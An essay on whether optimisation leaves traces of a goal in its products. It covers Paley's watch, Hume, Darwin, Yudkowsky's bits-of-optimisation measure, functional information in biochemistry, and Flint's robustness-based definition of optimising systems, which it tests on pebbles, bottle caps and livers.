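# Whether optimisation leaves traces of a goal in its products: improbable structure, selection and the problem of non-optimised things

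## The question: from a found object to a process and a purpose

People regularly infer from an object how it came about and what it is for. An archaeologist who picks up a flaked flint may conclude that someone struck it to get a cutting edge. A biologist who dissects an eye concludes that something in the animal's ancestry favoured sight. For centuries it was mainly theologians who reasoned this way, using what is called the design argument to claim that living things have a structure only an intelligent creator could have given them. Archaeologists, biologists and people who look for life on other planets now reason in much the same way, without the theology, when they have a product but no record of how it arose. How much can they establish from the product alone about the process that made it, and about the goal of that process, if it had one?

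The standard example is a watch lying on a heath. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley contrasts it with a stone. If someone asked how the stone came to be there, one might answer that it had lain there for ever. Paley argues that this answer would not do for the watch because of its mechanism. A coiled spring turns the box around it, a chain and a series of wheels carry the motion to the hand, and the sizes and teeth of the wheels make the hand cross the dial at a steady rate. The wheels are brass, which does not rust. The cover over the face is the only glass part of the watch, and an opaque cover would hide the hour. If the parts had other shapes or sizes, or were arranged in another order, the watch would either not move or move in a way that was no use.

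The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* identifies two marks in this description. The watch does something that an intelligent agent would value, and it could not do so if its parts had a different size or arrangement. Paley then claims that organisms have the same two marks to a higher degree, and that anything with these marks had a designer. His argument doesn't require eyes to resemble watches in any other way, so the many differences between the world and a machine don't count against it. But the marks must be reliable evidence of a designer, so the argument fails if anything else can produce them.

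Paley also saw that there is more than one question to ask. A watch that often goes wrong, or that contains a few parts whose use nobody can find, is still plainly a designed thing, and he separates the question "with what design" someone made a machine from the question whether there was "any design at all". Yet his main conclusion, that there was an artificer who understood the construction and intended the use, runs together three claims that need different evidence:

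1. The watch is not a product of chance.
2. An optimisation process made it, meaning a process that makes outcomes high in some ordering (watches ranked by accuracy, say) more likely than they would otherwise be.
3. That process had a particular goal, such as telling the time.

One can accept that an object did not arise by chance without concluding that a process optimised it. A salt crystal has flat faces because of the way its atoms pack, and no process selected cubes over other shapes for what cubes do. One can also be sure that something optimised an object but not know what for, like a museum visitor looking at an unlabelled brass instrument.

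Paley has no room for these stopping places, largely because of how he defines his terms. He defines chance as "the operation of causes without design", and says it can produce a wart or a pimple but never an eye. On that definition, anyone who rules out chance has already arrived at design. He considers laws of nature and a general "principle of order" as alternatives, but dismisses both. His argument that a law is only the way in which some agent acts begs the question. He has a better argument against a blind principle of order, which he thinks would produce order everywhere, whereas we find order in the eye but not in the outline of a coast, where it would be useless. Any rival to design has to explain this difference.

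### Processes, targets and goals

The definition of an optimisation process deliberately leaves out minds. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives natural selection and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as examples. Deep Blue was far better than almost any human at choosing chess moves but could do nothing else of note. So it makes little sense to call something a powerful optimiser without saying which ordering it optimises for.

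Suppose a shepherd wants heavier fleeces and breeds only from the woolliest sheep. Nobody manages the flock on a nearby hillside, but the winters kill thin-coated sheep before they can breed. Over generations both flocks get woollier. Heavy fleeces are the *target* in both cases, meaning the ordering or set of outcomes towards which a process pushes, whether or not anything represents it. Only the shepherd clearly has a *goal*, a target that the system pursuing it represents or that we can rightly attribute to that system. (Whether a bare target is enough for a goal is disputed.) Both flocks change through *selection*, the retention of some variants over others because of what they do. Natural selection is the case in which the variants are heritable and differ in reproduction, and nobody needs to choose among them.

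The phrase "more likely than they would otherwise be" implies a comparison with a *baseline*, the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold without the optimisation process. For the shepherd, the baseline is the fleeces the flock would have had if the shepherd had left it alone. If the shepherd's winters are cold too, that baseline already includes some fairly heavy fleeces.

A feature can also be useful without having been favoured for that use. Cabinet-makers in Paley's day smoothed mahogany with the skin of the dogfish, a small shark, and Paley grants that it would be going too far to say the fish had rough skin for their sake. The skin's power to polish wood is a *by-product*, a feature that exists because of selection on something else or as a side effect of other activity. Paley thought such cases had very little place in nature. He asks whether anyone could believe that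 the eye formed without any regard to vision, and that the animal then discovered it could see with it.

It also matters whether the object in hand is a product of optimisation or does some optimising itself. A bottle cap is a product, because somebody worked out its thread and lining so that the liquid stays in, and very few lumps of plastic would do the job. But the cap does no searching, and it fails on a bottle with a wider neck. A running chess program searches for moves that make a win more likely. It can find them from any of an enormous number of positions, and it finds different ones when the opponent plays differently. (Programmers optimised the program too, but a spectator could see what it does without knowing that.) Breeding is both an optimiser and a product. Shepherds who choose which dogs to mate push the litters towards good herding, and their methods come from generations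 of breeders who copied whatever had worked. The resulting dog is also an optimiser, since it can bring scattered sheep into a pen from wherever they stand.

The cap's structure is therefore the only evidence available, as it is for a flint on a table. With the program or the dog, one can also change the circumstances and watch what happens.

### A third kind of explanation

The philosopher David Hume had already questioned whether good work implies a clever workman in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His sceptical character Philo imagines someone who admires a fine ship and forms a high idea of the carpenter, only to find "a stupid mechanic" who copied others. The art had improved over many ages through trials, mistakes and corrections. In this story, an optimisation process did produce an excellent ship for sailing, and the admirer's mistake is to infer the builder's intelligence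 from it. Philo adds that, for all anyone can tell from the world, its maker might be several deities working together, or an infant deity who abandoned a poor first attempt.

Later in the *Dialogues*, Hume's character Philo tries out an explanation without a designer, adapted from the ancient philosopher Epicurus. Suppose a finite amount of matter stays in motion and passes through one arrangement after another. Most arrangements are chaotic and dissolve at once, but sooner or later one forms whose parts happen to support one another, and so it lasts. The fit between an animal's parts would then not be evidence of a designer, since an animal whose parts did not fit would not be there to observe.

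Philo's opponent Cleanthes objects that the hypothesis explains only what a form needs in order to last, while animals have much more than that. People, he says, could have survived with one eye and one ear, and without camels or magnetic compasses. Philo concedes that his hypothesis is incomplete.

Paley knew an argument of this kind and rejected it in a few scornful pages. In the version he considers, nature tried every possible form and a single test removed those that were not viable. He objects that nothing of the sort happens at present. If it had happened in the past, we should find unicorns and mermaids, or at least nations of people with no fingernails or a different number of fingers, since such people could live perfectly well. And the survivors would not fall into the orderly classes we find among plants and animals. These are good objections to that version of the argument.

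In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, a memoir he wrote late in life for his family, Darwin (1958) recalls that he once found Paley's argument conclusive, but says that it fails now that we know of natural selection. We can no longer argue, he writes, that an intelligent being must have made the beautiful hinge of a bivalve shell, as a man makes the hinge of a door. He saw no more design in variation and selection than in the course of the wind.

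Paley himself came close to the reason. He imagines that the watch on the heath contains moulds, lathes and files with which it makes another watch. He argues that the parent watch would need explaining just as much as its offspring, and so would the grandparent, since a chain with infinitely many links can no more hold itself up than a chain with ten. But he adds that if the difficulty grew smaller the further back we went, we might exhaust it by going back far enough. Organisms can meet this condition, unlike watches that copy themselves perfectly, because they copy themselves with occasional errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who explains that these errors give their bearers advantages and disadvantages, so some reproduce more than others and the useful errors accumulate. The further back we trace a line of ancestors, then, the less adaptation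 there is to explain. This also accounts for Cleanthes' second eye, which need not be necessary for life as long as animals with two eyes left more offspring.

The same article describes a programming exercise by the biologist Richard Dawkins that shows how much difference accumulation makes. The goal is to produce the 28-character line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from an alphabet of 27 symbols. A program that starts afresh each time has one chance in 27 to the power of 28, or roughly one in 10 to the power of 40, on every attempt. A second program copies a random string with occasional mistakes, keeps whichever copy is closest to the line, and copies that one in turn. It produced the line in 43 generations. The exercise is limited as a model of nature because Dawkins wrote the line into the program beforehand, which makes it more like selection by the shepherd than selection by the hillside.

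With a third explanation available, the word "purpose" no longer has one clear sense. "The hinge is for closing the shell" can mean that somebody intended it to close the shell, that such hinges exist because ancestors whose shells closed well left more descendants, or only that the hinge is useful for closing the shell, as dogfish skin is useful for polishing. Paley insisted that a means could not be suited to an end unless someone had contemplated that end. If Darwin is right, the hinge is a counterexample, because it has a target but no evident goal. Biologists and philosophers still argue over whether natural selection maximises anything and, if so, what.

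In *On the Origin of Samples*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2016) asks whether anyone could tell an evolved organism from an engineered one. He counts evolution as a powerful optimisation process without purpose or intention, and observes that it has produced springs, gears and compasses. He argues that the usual clues fit both origins. Leftover features are found in organisms and in machines, such as the wings of flightless birds and the ashtrays in airliners. A flaw may come from a process without foresight, like the blind spot in an eye, or from an incompetent engineer, like a comparable fault in a car. He concludes that any test for intelligence that relies on examining the product must fail. This seems too strong even by his own account, since he also accepts that a long enough passage of readable text in a genome would prove that an engineer had been at work. But such a signature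 is something engineers add to a design, and gears as such do not carry one. Dawkins, whom Yampolskiy quotes, holds that an engineer can usually work out from an object's structure what it is for. That may well be true of eyes and gears, but it identifies only the target and leaves open whether anything had that target as a goal.

### Two difficulties

Even the more modest conclusion, that some optimisation process was at work, faces two problems. The first is that a structure is improbable only relative to a baseline, an assumed process that might have produced it. The weasel sentence has a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 40 if every attempt starts from nothing, but is close to certain after enough rounds of copying and keeping. When Paley ridicules the idea that machines arose without inventors, his baseline is a mass of molten metal running into every possible figure. A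 watch is extremely improbable on that baseline, and so is an eye if we shuffle its matter in the same way, but that does not make an eye improbable on every process that lacks a designer. The baseline also has to suit the process in question. Any sheep is extremely improbable if the baseline is shuffled atoms, but we cannot infer from that whether there was a shepherd. Modern versions of the design argument, which compare how probable a structure is under rival explanations, have the same problem.

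The other difficulty is that anyone can invent a target afterwards. The stone on the heath has some exact shape, and on almost any baseline the probability of that shape is tiny. Someone who names it as the target after seeing the stone can make the stone look more remarkable than the watch. Paley had met the objection that there is no point in computing the odds against something that has already happened. He answered that we must always compute them when the question is whether chance produced a "useful or imitative conformation". He therefore accepts only usefulness or resemblance to something as a target, which rules out the stone's exact shape.

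It does not rule out much else, because uses are easy to find. Dogfish skin has one, and so do Cleanthes' camels. Darwin had a harder case, which his son Francis reports in a note to the memoir. A man builds his house by fitting together broken pieces of rock. Must we believe that someone ordained their shapes in advance for him? The builder went through a heap and kept the pieces that fitted. Each sits so snugly in its gap that anyone who saw only the two might think one had been cut for the other, but selection accounts for the fit, and it left no mark on the rock. If the house fell down and one piece ended up on a heath, a passer-by would have no more reason to ask about it than Paley had to ask about his stone.

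## Measuring how improbable an outcome is for a given goal

Whether a watch or an eye is improbable depends on the baseline and on the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, makes both of them inputs to a calculation. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, wanted a number for how far a process had pushed the world up some ordering of outcomes. The calculation has three steps:

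1. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Ties are allowed.
2. Find the outcome that occurred, and add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high. If every outcome is equally likely, this just means counting them and dividing by the total.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the result.

bits of optimisation = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

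An outcome in the top half of the baseline therefore scores at least 1 bit, one in the top quarter scores at least 2, and each further bit halves that share. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even for very improbable outcomes. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The second step counts better outcomes as well as the actual one because an exact outcome, such as the exact shape of Paley's stone, is nearly always improbable. If we rank stones by how well they cut, most are at least as good as Paley's, so his stone is not improbable for that goal. Someone could still make it look improbable by choosing the ranking after seeing the stone.

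Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times, and more heads are better. This is what three results score against two baselines, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time:

| Result | Fair coin | 90% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 10 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 9 heads | 6.5 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 8 heads | 4.2 bits | 0.1 bits |

With a fair coin, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the probability is about 35%. If tails were better, ten heads would be the worst possible result and would score zero with either coin. The figure of 10 bits therefore depends on the row of coins, the ordering of outcomes and the baseline probabilities, and it means little unless all three are stated.

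Measuring optimisation in bits is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (roughly, disorder) does not fall. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch decides whether the world survives. If it was equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly is worth 1 bit, and whoever sets it must shed one bit of entropy elsewhere, for instance as a photon of waste heat. The photon does not cancel the gain, because the ordering ranks outcomes only by the position of the switch.

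### The same formula in biochemistry

Biochemists arrived at almost the same formula by another route. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, develop an idea that they credit to a 2003 paper by the biologist Jack Szostak. They wanted to measure the complexity of a molecule by what it does, and not by how intricate it looks. They choose a function x, such as binding to a particular chemical, and write Eₓ for how well a molecule performs it. F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. The *functional information* is then

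I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

This is Yudkowsky's measure with configurations ranked by degree of function and, in the simplest version, treated as equally probable. A configuration with the lowest degree of function scores zero. If only one of N configurations has the highest degree of function, it scores log₂ N bits, which is enough information to pick it out from the others.

One of their examples is a ten-letter message that would bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, as would MAINSTFIRE and perhaps some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 (about 141 trillion) possible strings would get a quick response, which gives about 37 bits (they print 36). If only one string worked, the figure would be about 47 bits.

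For molecules, researchers can measure the fraction instead of guessing it. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, a small molecule that cells use as a source of energy. According to Hazen and colleagues' account of the results, binding ten times as strongly takes about 10 more bits, so sequences that bind that strongly are about a thousand times rarer.

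Hazen and colleagues also generated ten million random programs for Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve, and counted how many times each could carry out a given logical operation. As they raised the required number of repetitions, the bits jumped at certain points, such as between 48 and 49, rather than rising smoothly. They suggest that programs can do the task in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum number of repetitions, and that a jump occurs where the requirement exceeds one of these maximums. When they scored strings of 100 random digits by how many 1s they contained, the bits rose smoothly.

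Real chemistry makes some sequences more often than others, so the assumption that all configurations are equally likely is a convenient simplification. Hazen and colleagues say that the formula extends to unequal probabilities, but researchers still have to find out what those probabilities are. An RNA that scores highly when all sequences are treated as equally likely may score much lower when the probabilities reflect the chemistry of a real pond.

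### A proposed law of nature

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues (2023) propose a law that the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend it to apply to stars and minerals as well as organisms. There are about 20 kinds of mineral among the oldest in the cosmos, while Earth now has more than 5,900. In their view, the minerals we find are those that the conditions did not destroy.

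This works only because they use "function" so broadly that merely lasting counts as one. By that definition, a salt crystal is under selection for remaining a salt crystal. Hume's character Philo had a similar thought. If selection has to depend on what the variants do, a salt crystal probably isn't under selection.

Wong and colleagues suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, which has a rich organic chemistry and no known life. Acetylene on its surface might form graphene, a sheet of carbon that traps hydrogen. The trapped hydrogen could then help to rebuild methane, the starting material for all of this chemistry, and so keep the system going. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for graphene. But graphene might form there for ordinary chemical reasons, whether or not it helps to rebuild methane, and finding it would not by itself show that functional information had increased. Wong and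 colleagues concede that nobody can currently calculate functional information for most complex systems, because that would require knowing how well all the other possible configurations perform.

They report that biologists have been the most vocal opponents of the underlying idea that minerals evolve, because they hold that only living things do. A more serious worry is that the law is close to a truism. Selection for a function retains the configurations that perform it better, and usually fewer configurations perform at the higher level, so the number of bits rises almost by definition wherever selection succeeds. The law would be more informative if it predicted that selection always becomes stricter or that the range of possible configurations always grows. But Wong and colleagues accept that minerals almost stop evolving when a planet freezes, that mass extinctions interrupt the evolution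 of life, and that functions can decay when nothing selects for them. With so many exceptions, it's hard to say what observation would count against the law.

*Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) asks whether information rises in successful lineages because of a general law or as a side effect of rising fitness. In its experiments with self-copying programs, information was under strong selection. The paper concludes that information must increase in a fixed environment, but adds that past extinctions suggest it may not always have been increasing. This supports the claim that selection increases information when the environment is fixed, but not a general upward trend. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) accepts the law more readily, treating increasing functional information as one reflection of the direction of time.

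### Orderings or utilities

An ordering shows that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. If a process reaches the second best of three outcomes, it seems to deserve more credit when that outcome is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post, looks for a measure that takes these differences into account.

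It begins with Yudkowsky's version. If all outcomes count equally, reaching the second best of eight is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Replacing the count with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the action, gives the general formula above. An action whose result is uncertain scores the average of the bits over its possible results, so an even chance of a 10-bit or a 0-bit outcome scores 5 bits.

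Using utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, instead of ranks creates a problem. The standard theory of utility fixes these numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A measure that changes when we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by ten therefore depends on an arbitrary choice.

One proposal avoids this by counting all utilities upwards from the worst outcome. It then scores an outcome by the fraction of the expected utility above that floor that comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good. Take four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best one supplies half of the total, so reaching it scores 1 bit. Now add a fifth outcome that is worth −1,000 and can never happen. Measured from this lower floor, the four real outcomes are almost equally valuable, and the same achievement scores almost the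 2 bits that the ranks alone would give. An impossible disaster shouldn't affect the score. The proposal also fails with just three outcomes, because the worst contributes nothing above the floor and the second best therefore always scores zero, however close it comes to the best.

In another proposal, the researcher John Wentworth makes each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code built for those probabilities. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't give a useful scale. The difference between two actions in bits equals the difference in their expected utilities, so multiplying every utility by ten multiplies that difference by ten without changing any preferences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* ends without a satisfactory measure.

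One commenter on the post suggests dropping bits and counting how many standard deviations better the result is than the default. Another argues that optimisation needs only an ordering of outcomes, and that utilities are for agents who must choose between gambles. For example, someone choosing between a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a better one needs to know how much better it is. An ordering seems to be enough for found objects at least, since an archaeologist who picks up a flint has only one outcome to rank and no gambles to choose between.

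### How many random tries?

The number of bits can be read as an amount of trial and error. If a random draw from the baseline has probability p of being at least as good as the observed outcome, a process that draws at random and keeps the best needs 1/p draws on average to get one that good. This average is 2 to the power of the number of bits.

Suppose a shepherd owns a sheep whose fleece only one sheep in 1,024 would match in an unmanaged flock. That is 10 bits, so someone picking sheep at random would need to look at 1,024 on average. This is also roughly the value of N that makes a best fleece of exactly that weight most likely. The estimate is loose, however. The chance that the best of N sheep is at least this good is

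1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is already 5% with 53 sheep and reaches 50% with about 710. With about 3,070 sheep, there is only a 5% chance that none of them has a fleece at least as heavy. So a single 10-bit fleece is compatible with a search through anything from about fifty sheep to about three thousand.

Ten heads in a row is a worse guide to how much searching was done, because no set of ten tosses can have more heads. Someone who kept the best of a million sets would almost certainly have ten heads too, so the 10 bits put no upper limit on the search. Very rare outcomes are also hard to measure by sampling. Hazen and colleagues' sample of ten million random programs can't directly show how rare something is if it occurs less than once in ten million, which is about 23 bits. For anything that rare, one has to extrapolate or understand the system well enough to calculate the probability.

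N is also only an equivalent number of random tries, and the real process may have worked quite differently. Dawkins's line about the weasel has an improbability of about 133 bits under random typing, but his copying program reached it in 43 generations.

### What the score leaves out

The weasel also illustrates a complaint that several people made in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, that the measure ignores resources. It has no term for the number of trials, the time taken or the difficulty of the search. A one-line program that prints a thousand heads scores 1,000 bits against a fair coin, while the message that saves the house scores 37. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ vastly.

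Yudkowsky accepts that he isn't measuring effort and argues that effort is a poor place to start, because what is hard for one mind is trivial for another. A program can now provably play perfect checkers, so if easy problems didn't count, playing checkers would take no optimisation, which he regards as absurd. He thinks impressiveness is more complicated than optimisation. When we see a short program that solves many problems, we give credit once, for writing the program, although the program has to find each solution separately.

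This seems a fair defence as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of intelligence or effort. Leaving effort out may even be an advantage for a found object, since the object often carries no record of it. But it means we can't tell from a high score whether the process was a clever search or an enormous blind one.

*Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) makes a more basic objection. Chiara Marletto is a physicist who works on constructor theory, which states the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible. She argues that calling things that look designed "improbable" is misleading, because the probabilities of independent things multiply. Two unrelated objects with 10 bits of improbability each would have 20 bits together, so the pair ought to look much more designed than either object alone. But one animal's eye and another animal's pancreas don't look more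 designed when placed side by side on a table, whereas an eye and a pancreas in the same animal do, because both contribute to its reproduction.

She instead proposes counting the parts that have to be right for a common task. She thinks of anything that performs a task accurately as following a recipe made up of smaller recipes. A sub-recipe is *fine-tuned* if almost any slight change to what it does would make the whole perform the task much less accurately. Her example is the mechanism that produces insulin, where a small change would impair what the whole organism does. A thing's appearance of design increases with the number of different fine-tuned sub-recipes it can carry out for one task. Two unrelated organs have no common task, so their counts can't be added together.

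This count is close to Paley's point that the watch would fail if its wheels had other sizes, and it captures something that a measure in bits leaves out. But to apply "almost any slight change", we have to say which changes are slight and what share of them do harm, which reintroduces a baseline, though only a small one around the actual object. The count also depends on how finely we divide the recipe, since the winding mechanism of a watch could be one part or five.

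Adding bits is sometimes correct, despite the objection. If two shepherds on different islands each breed a 10-bit fleece, they have done 20 bits of selection in total. Marletto is right that this total doesn't describe how designed the pair looks. It measures how much the outcomes differ from the baseline, while she is asking how well the parts of a thing work together.

The measure is hardest to apply to processes that nobody would normally call optimisation. Water runs downhill and collects in a lake at the bottom of a valley. If the lake covers a thousandth of the valley, and our baseline puts each drop anywhere with equal probability, a drop that ends up in the lake scores about 10 bits for lowness. If the baseline includes gravity and the shape of the ground, the drop was almost certain to end up there and scores close to zero. We have to choose the baseline before we can use the formula,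 and because the baseline is supposed to leave out the optimisation process, we first have to decide whether gravity is one.

Yudkowsky argues that describing a system as an optimiser is useful only when this works better than simpler descriptions. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no point in adding that it wants to. The description is typically useful when we can disturb a system and still predict where it will end up, though not the steps in between. He stresses that this depends on what the observer knows, and that a powerful enough mind could treat even a human being as a set of moving parts.

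One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that finding the right default probabilities is practically the whole problem. A reply describes a robot that tidies rooms. Without the robot, there is a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room will be tidy, so a tidy room counts as 11 bits. This figure doesn't shrink as we become more certain that the robot will succeed, because it depends on what would have happened without the robot. Anyone who distrusts such counterfactuals can set up the same messy room twice and leave the robot out of one. We can't run the same test for an eye, because we have no second Earth where animals evolved without natural selection.

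## What counts as non-optimised

A baseline is meant to describe the world without optimisation, and there are at least four ways to imagine such a world. They mostly give the same answer for a watch, which makes them easy to confuse, but they give different answers for a pebble from a river bed. Suppose the pebble is grey, about the size of an egg and much rounder than the broken rock under the cliff it came from, and that rounder stones rank higher.

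One option is to compare the pebble with a uniformly random arrangement of its atoms. Almost every such arrangement is a thin gas, so any solid lump is extremely improbable, and a round one even more so. By this standard the pebble is highly optimised, but the jagged rock under the cliff and the cliff itself are nearly as optimised. This baseline is attractive mainly because it is easy to calculate with, as when biochemists treat all RNA sequences as equally likely.

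"Non-optimised" could also mean whatever physics does if left alone. Rocks that fall into a river tumble along the bed and lose their corners first, because the corners stick out. After enough miles most of them are round, so by this definition a pebble is non-optimised. Taken literally, though, the definition makes everything non-optimised, since nobody intervened in the evolution of the eye and a watchmaker's hands obey the same physics as the river. *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, an unfinished LessWrong post, calls optimisation a statistical phenomenon that is not immediately evident from the laws of physics. That may be so, but it doesn't put optimisation outside those laws. People who talk about what physics would do if left alone usually mean physics without people, or without living things.

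A narrower comparison removes one named process and keeps everything else. Suppose one in a thousand rocks under the cliff is as round as the pebble, and four in five stones in the river bed are. To measure the effect of the river's tumbling, we compare the pebble with the rocks under the cliff, which gives about 10 bits of optimisation. If we suspect that a stonemason ground it smooth, we compare it with the stones in the river bed, which gives about 0.3 bits. Biologists make this kind of comparison with neutral models, which leave out natural selection but keep mutation and chance.

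Finally, "non-optimised" could mean that nothing selected the pebble for a particular effect. The river wears stones down, but it doesn't keep the round ones because of anything roundness does. In that sense the pebble's roundness is non-optimised, even though tumbling made it far more likely. If a child looking for something that will roll then takes this pebble, the child has selected it for rolling without changing it. Its grey colour is still unselected, because the child would have taken a brown one just as happily.

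So the same pebble can count as highly optimised or not optimised at all, depending on which process or effect we have in mind. The question "was this optimised?" is therefore incomplete. To find out whether a process acted on an object, we should compare the object with what we would expect without that process. To find out what the object is for, we also need to know which of its effects the process selected for. This doesn't settle whether gravity is an optimisation process.

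### A ball, a tree and a satellite

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, tries to recognise optimisation without a baseline. Flint, who writes about artificial intelligence, looks at how a whole system moves and not at how improbable its final state is. The definition has three parts:

1. There is a large set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*.
2. From any of them the system tends to move into a much smaller set of states, the *target configuration set*.
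3. It still does so if something disturbs it on the way.

The simplest example is a ball in a valley. It rolls to the bottom wherever in the valley we put it down, and if we push it partway back up, it rolls down again. It still reaches the bottom if we change its position or speed, but not if we change its shape, since a cube would stay where it was. A ball that starts on the far side of the ridge ends up somewhere else.

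Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If we build a barrier across the slope, gravity alone can't get the ball past it, but a capable robot can lift the ball over. The system with the robot therefore withstands more kinds of disturbance. Flint treats this as a stronger degree of optimisation and draws no sharp line between the two systems. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing one bit of its memory might stop it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls the second possibility *retargetability*, meaning that a tiny change produces an equally robust system with a different target. No tiny change to the bare valley would make the ball roll to a different place.

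A program that finds the square root of two works much like the ball. It starts from a guess and repeatedly steps down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. One can overwrite the guess while the program is running and it will still reach the answer, whereas doing this to most programs causes a crash or a wrong answer. Some starting guesses fail in the essay's code, although Flint says that any will do. A guess of −1 ends at minus the square root of two, and a guess of 23 gets further from the answer with every step. Finding the edge of the basin takes some work even for a program of a few lines.

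Flint's tree grows in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Starting from a seed or a sapling, the system moves towards states that contain a full-grown tree. If we cut off a branch, we still get a full-grown tree, though with a different shape, and a tree cut off at the base can sprout a new trunk. Natural selection explains how such seeds came to exist, but it isn't the optimiser here, because it doesn't make this seed grow. The DNA isn't the optimiser either, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree. Flint concludes that no separate part of the tree optimises the rest, and that we look for one because we habitually imagine a mind in charge.

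A satellite is different. If something nudges it, it simply follows a new orbit and has no tendency to go back to the old one, so it isn't an optimising system. (Later in the essay Flint lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. The earlier verdict seems right, since a limit cycle draws in nearby paths and an ideal orbit does not.)

Flint's test and Yudkowsky's measure can disagree in both directions. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin score 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure but fail Flint's test, because bumping the table would probably have produced some tails, so nothing was steering the coin towards heads. The ball at the bottom of its valley passes Flint's test easily but scores almost nothing on Yudkowsky's measure if the baseline includes gravity. Flint's test also works only on a system that is still running. Someone who finds a ball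 at the bottom of a valley can push it and watch whether it rolls back. Someone who finds a round pebble would have to test the river that shaped it, which may have dried up.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint tests the definition on two difficult cases from Daniel Filan, another AI researcher. Filan objected to definitions under which a thing optimises some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were missing or behaved at random. Under such a definition, a bottle cap optimises for water in the bottle, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that some other optimiser designed. The broad definition of an optimisation process, as anything that makes good outcomes more likely, has the same weakness.

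Filan was not comfortable ruling out the cap on the grounds that it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view of the coin that always lands heads. He thought a clumsy optimiser that makes complicated but predictable mistakes should still count, even if we can predict it from its code. He therefore added the example of his own liver, which nobody can describe simply. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and if the rest of his body stayed the same, it's hard to think of anything the liver could do that would leave more money in his bank account. But it seems absurd to say the liver optimises his bank balance.

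Flint has a good answer to the bottle cap example. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the system does not move from a large set of states to a smaller one. If we put a drop outside, it stays outside. A rock on a beach is similar, since its molecules stay bound together but do not gather again once the rock has broken up.

This excludes some things we might want to include, such as a machine that guards a chess position against every threat it can foresee but stops if anyone moves a piece. The machine never brings the board back from a wider set of positions to a narrower one, so if we look only at the board, it is no different from the cap. We can see the difference only if we include the approaching hands in the system, because the machine turns them away.

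Flint's answer about the liver is less satisfying. He says that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, forms an optimising system, because the person will overcome many obstacles to earning. But he thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is "the part that does the optimising", just as there is none to whether the star or the planet does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car.

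But Filan asked a more specific question, which we can answer by checking which disturbances the liver corrects. If a thief empties the bank account, its owner may work longer hours, but the liver carries on as before. If the owner's blood sugar drops, the liver releases more sugar. Filan later said much the same, that a liver is an optimiser but not of income. The owner's salary is a by-product of what livers do, and natural selection favoured livers for other effects.

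### Choosing how to describe the system

Flint's definition doesn't need a baseline, but it does need a *configuration space*, the set of states we allow the system to have. The target set has to be small compared with the basin, and how small it is depends on what we include in the description.

A system with ten possible states that always ends up in the same one looks like a far more powerful optimiser if we add to its description twenty switches that turn themselves off at every step. Twenty switches can be set in about a million ways, so the system now goes from about ten million starting states to one. A program that only sets a 64-bit number to zero takes about 18 billion billion starting values to one.

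Ordinary examples behave in the same way as these artificial ones. If we heat one end of a metal bar and leave it, its temperature evens out. If we describe the bar by the temperature at each point, it goes from any of a great variety of temperature patterns to a uniform one, and warming one end again doesn't stop it. This meets Flint's criteria for an optimising system. But if we describe the bar by the motions of its atoms, it ends in one of the overwhelming majority of possible states, since nearly all the ways of sharing out the energy look evenly warm. The target set is then almost the whole basin. Flint uses this second kind of description to argue that the universe, although it is becoming more disordered, is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

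The same problem arises with billiard balls. Flint says that a billiard table is not an optimising system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. But if the target is "no ball is moving", the table reaches it from almost any start and despite almost any disturbance.

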